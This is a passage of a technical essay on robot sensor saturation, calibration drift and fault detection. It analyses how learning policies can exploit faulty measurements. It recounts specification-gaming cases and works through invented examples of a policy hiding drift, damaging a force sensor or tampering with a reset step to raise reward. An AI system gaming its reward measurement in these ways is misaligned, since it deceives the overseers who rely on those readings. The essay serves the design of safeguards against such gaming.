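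Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used this measure to prepare a six-legged robot for losing a leg. They divided each leg's contact share into five levels from 0 to 1, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 kinds of gait. A search program called MAP-Elites made random changes to simulated gaits and kept the fastest it found of each kind. After 40 million trials, it had found gaits of about 13,000 kinds.

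*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes a search for different kinds of gait in a simulated six-legged robot. The researchers expected the search to find no gait in which the feet touch the ground 0% of the time, but it found one. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. It started on its feet, but this did not affect its score of zero because the researchers excluded the first few tenths of a second to measure the settled gait.

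The elbow gait occurred in simulation, and it involved no sensor damage or false readings. The researchers wanted the fastest gait of each kind and did not use foot contact as the reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* therefore classifies the gait as a valid solution. It would have counted as exploitation if a designer had rewarded low foot contact in the hope of getting light steps.

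Banning low foot contact would also rule out useful gaits. When Cully and colleagues removed a leg from the physical robot, the gaits that still worked well were those that used that leg least. The robot's median speed after adapting was 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait. A foot that never registers contact may be broken, missing or deliberately held up, and the sensor reading is the same in all three cases.

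*Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar catalogue for a simulated humanoid. In one fast jumping gait, the feet were on the ground 30% and 22% of the time. The method also rewards foot contact during part of the training. The share of time in contact depends on a whole attempt, which makes it awkward to train on, so the algorithm rewards contact at each step instead. It trains one copy of the policy to move faster and, for each foot, another copy to keep that foot on the ground more. It then combines the changes in the copies' parameters, using random weights, to create new gaits. The weights can be negative, so some combinations favour less contact.

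The humanoid's strangest gait appeared after the researchers removed the standard task's rule that ends an attempt when the torso drops below a set height. Batra and colleagues told Dharna and colleagues that the humanoid immediately fell over and used its hips to glide along with its torso and hands in the air. The contact share was close to 0 for each foot.

This case was also simulated, and the contact readings were correct. The account describes a missing rule rather than faulty physics, although Dharna and colleagues present it as an exploit of simulator bugs. Torso height had served as a second measurement. When a robot's feet are off the ground, a high torso means it is jumping, and a low torso means it has probably fallen. Without the height rule, the contact measure could not distinguish the two.

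### When a force sensor reaches its limit

A force-torque sensor usually sits between a robot's arm and its gripper. Inside it, metal beams bend slightly under load, and strain gauges attached to the beams change electrical resistance as they stretch. A stored matrix converts the gauge signals into three forces and three torques. The sensor responds only to loads that pass through it, so a wrist sensor barely registers a collision at the elbow. It also saturates when the load exceeds its measuring range.

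If a sensor can't read above 100 newtons (N), a penalty proportional to measured force is the same for 150 N as for 300 N. If more force also helps with the task, the robot gains by applying as much as it can.

In an invented example, an arm that pushes with a force of F newtons needs 600/F seconds to insert a part. It loses 0.1 points for each second and 0.01 points for each measured newton.

| True force | Time | Total cost, accurate sensor | Total cost, sensor with 100 N limit |
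|---|---|---|---|
| 75 N | 8 s | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 100 N | 6 s | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 150 N | 4 s | 1.90 | 1.40 |
| 300 N | 2 s | 3.20 | 1.20 |

With an accurate sensor, a force of about 77 N gives the lowest penalty. With the limited sensor, any force above about 110 N gives a lower penalty than 77 N does, and the penalty keeps falling as the force rises. A policy that tries widely varying forces will quickly reach this range, but one that starts near 77 N and changes in tiny steps might never reach it, because the penalty rises slightly between 77 and 100 N.

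Unlike with the vacuum, a larger penalty can help here, because a saturated sensor still reads 100 N and the robot is penalized for that much force. If the penalty is c points per measured newton, the lowest total penalty below the sensor's limit is 2√(60c), while the total for pushing ever harder approaches 100c. Gentle pushing therefore has the lower total once c exceeds 0.024. The robot is then slower, since the best force drops to about 50 N and the insertion takes 12 seconds. Designers can also treat excessive force as a violated limit instead of penalizing each newton.

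*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts the closest recorded case, which happened in a simulation in 1997. Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design control software for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The software had to brake the aircraft without straining the cable, the aircraft or the pilot. Almost immediately, the algorithm produced nearly perfect scores. It had found that a large enough force exceeded the biggest number the program could store, so the stored value rolled over to zero and the program registered no force.

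A reading that rolls over is worse than one that saturates, because it falls to the best possible value instead of stopping at the worst. Feldt's case involved no physical sensor, and the flaw was already in the calculation when the search began. But the case shows that a search for low measured force can lead to very high real force.

### Inertial sensors on impact

An inertial measurement unit combines accelerometers, which measure changes in velocity, with gyroscopes, which measure rotation. A typical accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs. When the robot accelerates, the mass lags behind its casing, and the electronics convert the displacement into a reading. At rest, the springs hold the mass up against gravity, so the sensor reads 1 g upwards. The software uses this to work out which way is down.

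Impacts saturate accelerometers because they change velocity very quickly. If a foot moving at 1 metre per second stops on a hard floor in one millisecond, its average deceleration is 1,000 m/s², or about 102 g. A sensor with a common limit of 16 g reads at most 157 m/s². Software that adds up the readings over that millisecond finds a change of only 0.16 metres per second, so it calculates that the foot is still moving at 0.84 metres per second. A penalty on measured acceleration would be no larger for this landing than for a 16 g one, and a reward for speed might reward the robot for movement that has already stopped.

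Strong vibration can also distort an accelerometer's average reading. Suppose the true vertical reading alternates evenly between 21 g and −19 g, which gives the correct average of 1 g. A sensor limited to ±16 g alternates between 16 g and −16 g instead, which gives an average of 0. The average no longer reflects gravity, so software that relies on it can't determine which way is down. Gyroscopes saturate in the same way. If a robot spins at 2,500 degrees per second for a tenth of a second and its gyroscope can measure only up to 2,000, the calculated turn is 50 degrees too small.

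An accelerometer read every 5 milliseconds may also miss a one-millisecond shock completely, or a filter may spread the signal out and lower its peak. If the accelerometer is mounted in the torso, the legs absorb part of the shock before it arrives, so a mild reading does not rule out a violent landing at the foot.

A search can exploit a short measuring window, as an experiment from outside robotics shows. Dharna and colleagues describe how Bird and Layzell, in 2002, let an evolutionary algorithm configure a real electronic circuit. The circuit was supposed to produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second, and they scored it on 2-millisecond samples, long enough for 50 cycles. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. It was working as a radio receiver, picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers that stayed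 stable just long enough to score well.

The measuring equipment in that experiment was intact, and the accelerometer would also be intact in a robot that learned to land with sharp, brief impacts. Researchers have built simulated training tasks around faults triggered by hard impacts, but these tasks are weaker evidence than a physical robot finding such a fault on its own.

### Optical flow close to the ground

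An optical-flow sensor is usually a small camera that points at the ground and measures how fast the surface texture moves across the image. Drones use it to estimate their speed. If the sensor is at height h and moves sideways at speed v without rotating, the ground directly below moves through its view at the angular rate

ω = v/h

The software multiplies this rate by its own estimate of the height, ĥ, to obtain the speed:

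estimated v = ĥ × ω = v × (ĥ/h)

The speed estimate is therefore wrong by the same proportion as the height. A height error of 5 cm changes the estimated speed by 2.5% at 2 metres, but by 50% at 10 cm. The same formula would let a walking robot that is rewarded for measured speed inflate its score by crouching. If its software assumes that the sensor is always 30 cm above the floor, and the robot crouches until the sensor is at 20 cm, its measured speed rises by half although it is moving no faster.

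Flying low also brings the sensor closer to saturation. The software measures movement by looking for the same patch of ground in two successive images, and it searches only a limited distance. If it can follow rates up to 8 radians per second, it can measure speeds up to 16 metres per second at a height of 2 metres, but only 0.8 metres per second at 10 cm. If a drone drifts sideways at 1.5 metres per second just before landing, the software may report 0.8, or match the wrong patch and report something else. A penalty on sideways speed at touchdown then stops growing as the actual speed rises, much like the force penalty above 100 N.

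Close to the ground, the image may also be blurred, and the drone's shadow can fill much of the view. Because the shadow moves with the drone, its edges stay almost still in the image and make the drone seem slower than it is. These errors follow from geometry, and the examples show only where a policy could gain from them.

### Tactile skins and the number of touches

A tactile skin covers a finger or another surface with many small cells whose electrical properties change under pressure. Some designs instead place a camera behind a soft gel and track how the gel deforms. Neither kind detects contact outside the area it covers, such as an object resting against the bare back of a finger. The soft material may also recover slowly after a long squeeze, so a cell can keep registering pressure for a while after the object has fallen. A robot rewarded for holding on can then earn reward for an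 object it has already dropped.

Wear also causes faults, and the reward determines which ones help the robot. A dead cell that always reads zero helps a robot that loses points for pressing too hard, while a short-circuited cell that always reads full pressure helps one that earns points for contact.

Robot learning involves enough contact for wear to matter. Each arm in *QT-Opt* made roughly 83,000 grasps on average. If a tactile skin's cells began to fail after 50,000 presses (an invented figure), the failures would start well before the end of such a run, after about 139 hours at one grasp every ten seconds. The uneven gripper wear in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* shows that long runs wear down hardware, but it does not show how long a tactile skin would last.

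### Could damaging a sensor pay?

Saturation ends when the load is removed, but overload can leave a lasting error. The beams in a force-torque sensor spring back only if the load stays below a certain level. Above that level, the metal stays slightly bent. This shifts the sensor's offset, so it no longer reads zero when nothing is touching it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one violent blow shifts a sensor's readings down by 20 N. The robot receives one penalty point for each measured newton, and the software counts negative readings as zero. The blow reads 100 N, the sensor's maximum, so it adds 40 more points than a normal contact of 60 N. After the blow, a normal contact reads only 40 N and adds 20 fewer points than before. The next two contacts offset the extra 40 points, and from the third contact on, the robot's total penalty is lower than if the blow had been a normal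 contact.

No policy in the vacuum, six-legged or humanoid cases damaged a sensor, let alone learned to do so because the damage increased its reward. Based on the numbers above, damage could increase reward, but a policy would have difficulty learning this on a physical robot. Training algorithms commonly credit an action only with the rewards that follow in the same attempt. If each attempt contains a single contact, the benefit of a damaging blow comes in later attempts, and the algorithm does not connect the two. Many robots also reset the force reading to zero before each attempt, which removes a constant offset.

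Reinforcement learning depends on repetition, but a sensor breaks only a few times, which makes the damaging blow harder to learn. Once the offset has shifted, it lowers the penalty for gentle contacts as much as for violent ones, so the algorithm gets no more evidence in favour of the blow. A simulator that modelled the damage and restored the sensor before every attempt would remove this obstacle, because the algorithm could compare thousands of attempts with and without the blow. With ten contacts per attempt, a policy that struck hard on the first would incur an extra penalty equivalent to 40 N once and save 20 N on each of the other nine, a net gain of 140 N.

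*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment, apparently simulated, in which a search algorithm found a use for rough handling of a gripper. The algorithm, MAP-Elites, was looking for ways to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers had disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the algorithm found a fast sweep that hit the box at the right angle to force the fingers apart and wedge the box firmly between them.

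## Calibration drift and how learning can hide it

A hard blow can shift a force sensor's offset instantly. Heat, vibration and wear usually degrade a robot's calibration more slowly, and the sensors keep producing believable readings while the stored calibration values become wrong. A robot that keeps learning during this drift can adapt its behaviour to the wrong values.

### What engineers calibrate, and what moves it

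Joint sensors measure angles from a stored zero position. If the zero of a shoulder joint is off by 0.1 degrees, the gripper at the end of an 80 cm arm is 1.4 mm from where the software calculates it to be. The arm still returns to the same spot every time, so the error is easy to overlook. According to *Modeling and Parameter Identification of a 3D Measurement System*, industrial arms return to a position within about 0.01 mm, but without calibration they reach a commanded position only within about 1 mm. Collisions, temperature changes and bending links affect this accuracy. *RoboCT*, a review of robot-mounted X-ray scanners, describes an ABB arm whose error fell from 1.53 mm to 0.07 mm once its calibration accounted for geometry, heat and play in the gears.

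A camera's optical calibration stores its focal length, its lens distortion and the point where its optical axis meets the image. *Variation of Camera Parameters due to Common Physical Changes* (2024) found that this point moved by 70 to 200 pixels after large changes to the focal length of zoom cameras, and by 10 to 20 pixels after changes to the camera's pose alone. For a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, a 10-pixel shift has about the same effect as turning the camera by 1 degree. A fixed lens should move less, but heat can still shift the image. *Improving Measurement Accuracy of Deep Hole Measurement Instruments through Perspective Transformation* studies the effect of a camera's own heat because the instrument's diameter readings kept increasing.

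The best figures on how much camera mounts shift come from wearable devices. In *RoboCap*, Ali, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) studied six-camera hats worn to record demonstrations for robots. In use, mechanical stress and heat rotated the cameras relative to one another by 0.2 to 1.1 degrees (median about 0.5). This made distances at arm's length wrong by 1 to 2 cm. Robot mounts may hold better or worse. *Spatially Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports slight shifts, possibly from an arm's vibration, that did no noticeable harm.

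*Six-Axis Force Torque Sensor Model-Based In Situ Calibration Method* warns that a force sensor can become less reliable once it is bolted to a robot. Resetting the sensor to zero before each attempt helps only if nothing is touching it at that moment. In *A Center-of-Pressure Guided Finger-Press Sensor for Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation*, the starting values of three force sensors sometimes shifted together, most often because the user was already resting a finger on the plate. If a gripper presses on a table with 5 newtons during a reset, every later contact force will read 5 newtons too low.

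Inertial sensors have a bias, a false reading at rest, that wanders at random. Its typical change after t seconds is σ√t, where σ describes the sensor. Ali and colleagues give σ = 3 × 10⁻⁵ for their gyroscopes, so after an hour the bias has typically moved by

3 × 10⁻⁵ × √3600 = 0.0018 radians per second

or about 0.1 degrees per second. Left uncorrected, that adds 6 degrees to the calculated heading every minute. The same sum for their accelerometers gives 0.012 m/s², enough to put a position calculated from acceleration alone 60 cm off after ten seconds.

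### One degree at half a metre

If a camera turns by an angle θ and the stored calibration does not change, the software misplaces a point at distance d by about

d × tan θ = 500 mm × tan 1° = 8.7 mm

This holds for turns to the side and up or down, but a turn about the line of sight leaves the centre of the picture where it was. *GeoProp* (2026) found the same pattern in a manipulation policy, which lost much less performance from this kind of error than from the other two.

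Suppose a reward gives 1 point when the camera measures a part within 5 mm of its target, and the software stores the target's position in the robot's coordinates. After the one-degree turn, the camera measures a perfectly placed part as 8.7 mm off, so it gets no point, and a part that is 8.7 mm off in the opposite direction measures as perfect. The rewarded placements form a circle of radius 5 mm around the wrong spot, and only about 5% of that circle is within 5 mm of the real target. A turn of just 0.57 degrees shifts the measurement by the full 5 mm tolerance, and the median drift in the hats was close to that.

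The error mostly cancels if the same camera also measures the target, because the measured positions of the part and target shift together. The error remains if the reward compares the camera's measurement with a stored position or with one calculated from the joint sensors.

### Solving AX = XB

Engineers use hand-eye calibration to find a camera's position relative to the arm. The usual procedure for a wrist camera uses a stationary printed marker, and *Markerless Multi-Modal Autonomous Robotic Inspection of Large Space Structures* (2026) follows this procedure. Let X be the camera's pose (its position and orientation) relative to the gripper.

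1. The arm moves to one pose. The joint sensors give the gripper's pose relative to the robot's base, E₁, and the image gives the marker's pose relative to the camera, M₁.
2. The arm moves to another pose, which gives E₂ and M₂.
3. Multiplying poses chains them together, so E₁XM₁ is the marker's pose relative to the base. The marker has not moved, so E₁XM₁ = E₂XM₂.
4. Rearranging gives (E₂⁻¹E₁)X = X(M₂M₁⁻¹), or AX = XB. Here A is the gripper's movement and B is the camera's.
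5. The arm visits more poses, and the software finds the X that best fits all the pairs.

The movements matter as much as their number. Write R for the rotation part of a pose, t for its position part and I for the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The position part of the equation is then

(R_A − I) t_X = R_X t_B − t_A

A rotation leaves its own axis unchanged, so R_A − I maps any shift along that axis to zero, and the camera's position along the axis cannot be determined from turns about that axis alone. The wrist therefore has to turn about at least two axes that are not parallel. Small turns also amplify measurement error. For a turn by φ, R_A − I multiplies a shift perpendicular to the axis by 2 sin(φ/2), which is 0.052 for 3 degrees, so an error of 1 mm in the measured movement becomes an error of about 19 mm in the estimated camera position.

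Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorHEC*, ran into this problem on a physical xArm6. In one recording, consecutive poses differed by only 1.5 to 3.8 degrees, and an existing method that compares neighbouring poses misplaced the wrist camera by 10.2 cm on average. When they gave its solver pairs of poses with more varied rotations, the error fell to 3.9 cm.

The equation takes the joint readings in A as correct. If a joint's zero is wrong, some of the error ends up in X.

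### Reference objects and self-calibration

A good fit does not prove that X is right, so engineers also check it against data the fit did not use. They can mount an object at a separately measured position, have the camera locate it before each session, and record the difference between the two positions. *Robust Camera-to-Mocap Calibration and Verification for Large-Scale Multi-Camera Data Capture* (2026) describes such a check for head-worn cameras. People put the headset on and took it off between five check recordings, and sometimes bumped its markers. The error grew over the series, which showed when the headset needed recalibration. The researchers also found that a poor calibration can be accurate in one part of the image and wrong in another, so checking a single object in the middle of the workspace isn't enough.

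The reference has errors too. Hwang and colleagues used printed boards as their reference, and the calculated positions of boards that had not shifted on their mounts still varied by about 3 to 4 mm, which is most of a 5 mm tolerance.

Self-calibration does not need the board. Hwang and colleagues' system reconstructs the surrounding scene from ordinary images and uses the joint readings to set its scale. With 15 arm poses, it located the physical robot's wrist and fixed cameras with average errors of 1.2 to 1.8 cm and 1.1 to 1.5 degrees. *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (Xie, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that needs only recorded video and joint angles. It tracks the gripper to get a rough camera pose, then adjusts the pose until a rendering of the robot lines up with the robot in the image. On about 57,000 real images of a Franka arm, its calculated points were off by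 8 mm on average.

The racing drone in *MonoRace* (2026) uses images of the gates it flies through to correct its camera angles. On real flight data, the software started with every angle 2 degrees off and ended within 0.6 degrees of a separate calibration. It measured success by the gates' outlines. If it had used lap times instead, a faster lap could have been mistaken for a better calibration.

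### Wrong camera positions in DROID

DROID is a public collection of robot demonstrations from 13 institutions. Each demonstration was recorded with two table-mounted cameras and one on the robot's wrist. Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) released it with camera positions. Their software started a new scene number whenever an operator reported moving the robot or a camera, but these reports were sometimes wrong. The DROID team later described the original camera calibrations as noisy and released more accurate ones for about 36,000 episodes.

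Outside checks also found large errors. *CtRNet-X* (2024) used the stored camera positions to draw the robot's outline on images from ten episodes. The outline's overlap with the real robot averaged 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.84 after re-estimation. Ten episodes are too few to represent the collection, and a larger check gave better results. For 225 scenes, *3DROID* (Cho, Lee and Kwak, 2026) compared the robot's distance in stereo images with the distance calculated from its joints and the stored camera position. A scene passed if it had at least 30 usable points and the typical ratio between the two distances was 0.85 to 1.15. With the original values, 80 scenes passed, compared with 114 using refined values from another project. These limits are loose, as they allow an error of about 15 cm at a distance of one metre, but some scenes may have failed only because they had too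 few usable points.

Those refined values came from *PointWorld* (2026), which adjusted each scene's cameras until the measured shape of the robot matched its known shape. It reports typical errors of 1.8 cm and 1.9 degrees. But the researchers had no true camera positions for DROID, so they compared their results with the 1% of scenes whose original calibration fitted best. For *DepthWorld* (2026), Bardhan, Sivic and Petrik rebuilt the DROID set-up in their laboratory and measured the camera positions with a printed board. A scene-by-scene method modelled on *PointWorld* was off by 7.2 cm and 3.0 degrees in that set-up.

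Bardhan and colleagues fitted all of a robot's scenes together, with one shared set of joint offsets and one wrist-camera position, because a joint with a wrong zero or a slipped wrist camera affects every recording from that robot. If software fits each scene separately and can change only the camera positions, it changes them to compensate for the robot's error instead of correcting it. Fitting the scenes together reduced the typical error in their laboratory to 4.9 mm and 0.39 degrees, and recovered the joint offsets to 0.14 degrees.

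Most evidence on what recalibration improves concerns images and 3D reconstructions. Cho and colleagues found that refined camera positions made rendered views match real ones more closely with all three reconstruction programs they tried. None of these comparisons included the same policy trained once on the old values and once on the new ones. Wrong values can still reach policies, because projects such as *Grounding Actions in Camera Space* (2025) choose DROID for its camera positions. *cVLA* (2025) filtered the DROID recordings by hand before using them. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) removed a term from its training target because the distance between camera and gripper magnified calibration errors so much that they could outweigh the movement the policy was supposed to learn.

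### Policies that tolerate what a reward cannot

Many policies still work well when the camera calibration is wrong. In simulation, *VersaCamVLA* lost only 0.43 percentage points of success under random errors of about 20 mm and 2 degrees. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) let a policy estimate its own camera's pose, with a typical error of 1.41 degrees. The policy succeeded 51.7% of the time with the estimated pose and 51.9% with the true pose. Other designs are sensitive to calibration errors. *Shadow* (2025) uses the calibration to mask robots in the policy's images. On a physical arm, its success with a mug fell from 98% to 64% under errors of about 1 cm and 5 degrees, and to 20% when the errors doubled.

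A policy that tolerates drift makes the drift harder to notice. If the camera turns by 2 degrees, a robust policy may work almost as well as before, but a reward that checks a position half a metre from the camera to within 5 mm will be off by 17 mm. An engineer who waits for the robot to become clumsy will notice the drift too late or not at all.

### How continued training hides the drift

For example, an arm might place parts at a stored target while an overhead camera measures each placement, with a reward that falls as the measured distance from the target grows. If the policy's real error along one line is a, and drift has added e to the camera's measurement, the measured error is a + e. Training pushes this sum towards zero, so a approaches −e, and the real error becomes as large as the drift while the measured error disappears.

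In the table, which uses invented numbers, the camera drifts by 0.01 mm per attempt. One policy is frozen, while the other keeps learning and removes 5% of the measured error after each attempt.

| Attempts | Drift | Frozen: measured error | Frozen: true error | Learning: measured error | Learning: true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 mm | 1 mm | 0 mm | 0.2 mm | 0.8 mm |
| 500 | 5 mm | 5 mm | 0 mm | 0.2 mm | 4.8 mm |
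| 1,000 | 10 mm | 10 mm | 0 mm | 0.2 mm | 9.8 mm |

The learning policy's measured error settles at 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 mm, the drift per attempt divided by the learning rate, and stays there however far the camera drifts. The frozen policy still works perfectly, but its measured reward keeps falling. That fall is the useful sign of drift, and continued learning removes it. If a sudden knock turns the camera by 1 degree, the learning policy's measured error jumps to 8.7 mm but is back under 5 mm after 11 attempts, so an average over several hundred attempts would hardly show the jump.

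When only a control sensor drifts, a policy that learns to compensate really does perform better. *G³VLA* (2026) describes a similar case. Its policy's success rate fell from 87.0% to 79.2% when it received random, wrong camera calibrations during testing. When the policy also trained with random calibrations, its success rate recovered to 83.8%. A similar policy with no calibration input scored slightly higher, at 84.6%, which suggests that the first policy had mostly learned to rely less on the calibration input.

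The *Results & Conclusions* page of a student project at Carnegie Mellon University gives a hint about constant errors. A network learned to correct for wrong camera positions, but the correction didn't help when the error changed at random from one episode to the next. The students concluded that the correction depends on errors staying consistent within a data source. Drift is consistent in this way over short periods.

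Researchers have observed policies adapting to miscalibrated inputs. The more dangerous effect, where reward stays high while accuracy falls, follows from the arithmetic above, but none of these experiments tested this by training a robot on a drifting reward sensor.

### When the calibration absorbs the task's errors

Learning can also hide drift by changing the stored calibration. Suppose a worn gripper drops every part 6 mm to the left, and an automatic routine is allowed to change the camera's stored position to raise the reward. The quickest way to do this is to move the stored position by 6 mm. Every placement then scores as perfect, but every part still lands 6 mm to the left. Task data cannot prevent this, because the reward depends only on the difference between the gripper's error and the stored correction.

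Calibration from images shows the same kind of exchange, which Bardhan and colleagues describe in scene-by-scene fitting. Hwang and colleagues measured the effect of letting the software adjust joint readings and lens values along with the camera's pose. On one physical recording, this cut the wrist camera's error from 8.1 cm to 1.4 cm. In simulated tabletop scenes, where the joint readings and lens values were already exact, it raised the error from 0.2 cm to 1.0 cm. Their system therefore holds those values fixed at first and adjusts them only if the images fit badly.

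These routines minimised disagreement between images and geometry and did not optimise task reward. The inference that a routine tuned on reward would absorb the task's errors is well supported, because reward usually carries far less information than thousands of matched image points.

A policy might also learn to influence a calibration that updates during training, though this too is an inference. If the software resets the force sensor at the start of each attempt, and the policy controls where the gripper rests during the reset, it could lower every later force penalty by pressing lightly on the table. The policy would then be tampering with the measurement through an ordinary maintenance step.

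### Keeping calibration apart from reward

The simplest protection is to calibrate on movements that the policy does not choose. *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (2026) does this for errors in how the arm carries out commands. Before each episode, the robot moves one axis at a time with known commands, and the software calculates gain, delay and drift from the response. The policy stays frozen, and the calculation uses no reward. A reference object can do the same for cameras if readings of it are never used to compute the reward.

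The software should change only what the calibration data can determine. *RoboCap-10k* (2026) re-estimates the angles of its cameras for every session but keeps the factory distances between them, because the image matches it uses do not determine those distances. Ali and colleagues accept a correction only if it reduces a residual on data left out of the fit and stays within about 1 degree of the device's factory value. If each correction instead had to stay within 1 degree of the previous one, many small errors could add up to a large one.

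During a training run, engineers can freeze the calibration and log its version and the raw sensor readings for every attempt. If they later find that a camera had moved, they can use the log to identify the affected attempts and recompute their rewards from the raw readings. Without those readings, they can only discard the attempts.

A correct recalibration can look like a failure. In the table above, fixing the camera after 1,000 attempts would make the learning policy's measured error jump from 0.2 mm to 9.8 mm. An engineer who judged the new calibration by the reward would reject it and keep the wrong one. Measuring the reference object shows which calibration is correct, and the policy then needs more training.

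Falling reward is a poor trigger for recalibration because it catches drift that lowers the score and misses drift that raises it. Over time, the errors that remain are the ones that raise the score. Better triggers include a collision, a remounted camera, a large temperature change, a fixed number of attempts, and a reference residual above a set limit. Statistical tests can help choose that limit. A designer can also reward the robot for visiting the reference object.

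The limit on camera drift should depend on the task. For example, if camera error may take up half of a 5 mm tolerance at half a metre, the camera should be recalibrated once it has turned by 0.29 degrees. Hwang and colleagues' self-calibration had errors above 1 degree on a physical arm, so it could not detect a turn that small. Bardhan and colleagues' 0.39 degrees would also be too coarse. When a reward requires this much precision, engineers still need to use a carefully measured reference object or have the reward compare the part and target in the same image.

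## Detecting faulty sensors

A robot can use a reference object to detect that its camera has moved, but only when it stops to look at the object. Between those stops, software has to test each reading as it arrives. The simplest tests use one sensor's recent history, and more complex ones compare a reading with those from other sensors or with a prediction.

### Range, rate and frozen values

A range check rejects readings that are physically impossible, such as an angle of 200 degrees on a joint that stops at 170. A rate check rejects impossible jumps between readings. If a joint turns at no more than 180 degrees per second and the software reads it 100 times a second, two successive readings should differ by at most 1.8 degrees plus noise. A jump of 5 degrees suggests a loose cable or a corrupted message.

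A frozen-value check flags a sensor whose readings change too little. Noise makes the last digits of most working sensors flicker, so a long run of identical readings suggests that the software is receiving an old value repeatedly. Suppose a working force sensor repeats its previous reading 30% of the time. The probability of twenty repeats in a row is 0.3²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. At 100 readings a second, a check that triggers after twenty repeats would give about one false alarm every nine years. The check doesn't suit sensors such as bump switches, which correctly read 0 for as long as nothing touches them.

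All three checks take a few readings from one sensor and mark the latest one valid or invalid. They catch broken wires and lost messages, but they miss any error that leaves the reading believable. A camera that has turned by 1 degree passes, and so does a force sensor that the software reset while the gripper was pressing on a table. A range check can catch saturation if it treats the last value of the range as invalid. For example, a force sensor with a limit of 100 newtons (N) reads 100 N during a 300 N push, so a check that accepts everything up to 100 N misses the error.

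### Duplicate sensors and voting

Two readings that disagree don't show which sensor is wrong. With three sensors for the same quantity, software can use the middle reading and flag the sensor that differs from the other two. One faulty sensor then can't move the result outside the range between the two good readings.

The benefit depends on the sensors failing separately. Suppose each of three sensors is faulty 0.1% of the time. If the faults are independent, at least two sensors are faulty together with a probability of

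3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶

If 5% of each sensor's faults have a cause that affects all three, such as heat or a bent bracket, the probability of a shared fault alone is 5 × 10⁻⁵, about 17 times the earlier figure.

Voting can also reject the one sensor that works. In November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 lost about 4,000 feet after leaving Bilbao because two of its three angle-of-attack sensors had stuck at nearly the same value. The flight computers used the two that agreed and pushed the nose down. Robots have similar weaknesses, such as three cameras on one bracket that all turn when the bracket does, much as the force sensors in the blood-pressure device sometimes shifted together.

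### Comparing different kinds of sensor

Sensors that work on different principles share fewer causes of failure. Fog degrades cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but has little effect on radar. To compare different sensors, software first converts their readings to a common quantity.

For example, a robot can measure how far its gripper moved in the last half second in three ways. It can track the gripper with a camera, calculate the movement from the joint angles, or add up accelerations from a motion sensor on the gripper. The pattern of residuals identifies a single faulty sensor:

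| Faulty sensor | Camera minus joints | Camera minus motion sensor | Joints minus motion sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Large | Large | Small |
| Joint sensors | Large | Small | Large |
| Motion sensor | Small | Large | Large |

If two sensors fail, all three residuals are usually large, and the table no longer helps. The conversions also depend on calibration, so a slight shift in a camera mount can trigger an alarm. To prevent such alarms, engineers have to widen the tolerance, which can let real faults go undetected.

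### The normalised residual test

A Kalman filter lets software compare a reading with a prediction based on everything the robot has measured so far. The filter keeps an estimate x̂ of the robot's state, such as the position and speed of a part, and a matrix P that describes the uncertainty of that estimate. At each reading, the software does the following:

1. It predicts the new state from the old one and the commands sent to the motors, and increases P to allow for errors in the prediction.
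2. It calculates the reading that the predicted state should produce, Hx̂, where H converts states to readings.
3. It subtracts this from the actual reading y to get the residual, r = y − Hx̂.
4. It calculates how much r should vary when nothing is wrong, S = HPHᵀ + V, where V describes the sensor's noise.
5. It corrects the estimate by Kr, where the gain K = PHᵀS⁻¹ is large when the sensor is more precise than the prediction.

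Between steps 4 and 5, the software can test whether the residual is plausible. It calculates

d = rᵀS⁻¹r

and rejects the reading if d exceeds a threshold. For a single quantity, d is the square of the residual measured in standard deviations. For several, S⁻¹ also accounts for errors that tend to occur together. Suppose a camera measures a part's position in two directions, and S has a variance of 4 mm² in each direction and a covariance of 3 mm². A residual of 3 mm in both directions gives d = 2.6, because the two errors usually have the same sign. A residual of 3 mm in one direction and −3 mm in the other is just as long but gives d = 18.

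If the noise follows a normal distribution and the model is right, d follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as r has components. In two dimensions, the probability that a good reading exceeds a threshold c is

e^(−c/2)

For a false-alarm rate of 1%, c is therefore −2 ln 0.01 = 9.21. At 10 readings a second, the software runs 36,000 tests an hour and raises about 360 false alarms.

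A threshold of 27.3 cuts this to one false alarm a day, but an error then has to reach about 5.2 standard deviations, instead of 3.0, to cross it on its own. Another remedy is to keep the threshold at 9.21 and require three failed tests in a row. This gives one false alarm in about 28 hours if the noise is independent from one reading to the next, but the software ignores any fault that lasts only one or two readings.

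These figures also depend on the assumed noise. If the real residuals are 1.5 times as large as S implies, the false-alarm rate at the 9.21 threshold rises from 1% to about 13%, or about 4,600 alarms an hour. Raising V gets rid of these alarms but also makes the test less sensitive to real faults.

### Adding up small residuals

A Kalman filter can absorb drift much as continued training can, with the gain K in place of the learning rate. If a part is stationary and the camera's measurement of it drifts by δ per reading, the residual settles where the correction Kr equals the drift:

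r = δ/K

With a gain of 0.002 and a drift of 0.001 mm per reading, the residual settles at 0.5 mm. If noise gives the residual a standard deviation of 1 mm, this shift is hard to see in any single reading. At 10 readings a second, a one-sided test on each reading, set to raise only one false alarm a day, would take more than two hours on average to detect the drift. By then the measurement would be off by about 80 mm.

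A cumulative-sum test looks for a small shift that persists. Let z be the residual in standard deviations. After each reading, the software updates a running total,

G_new = max(0, G_old + z − a)

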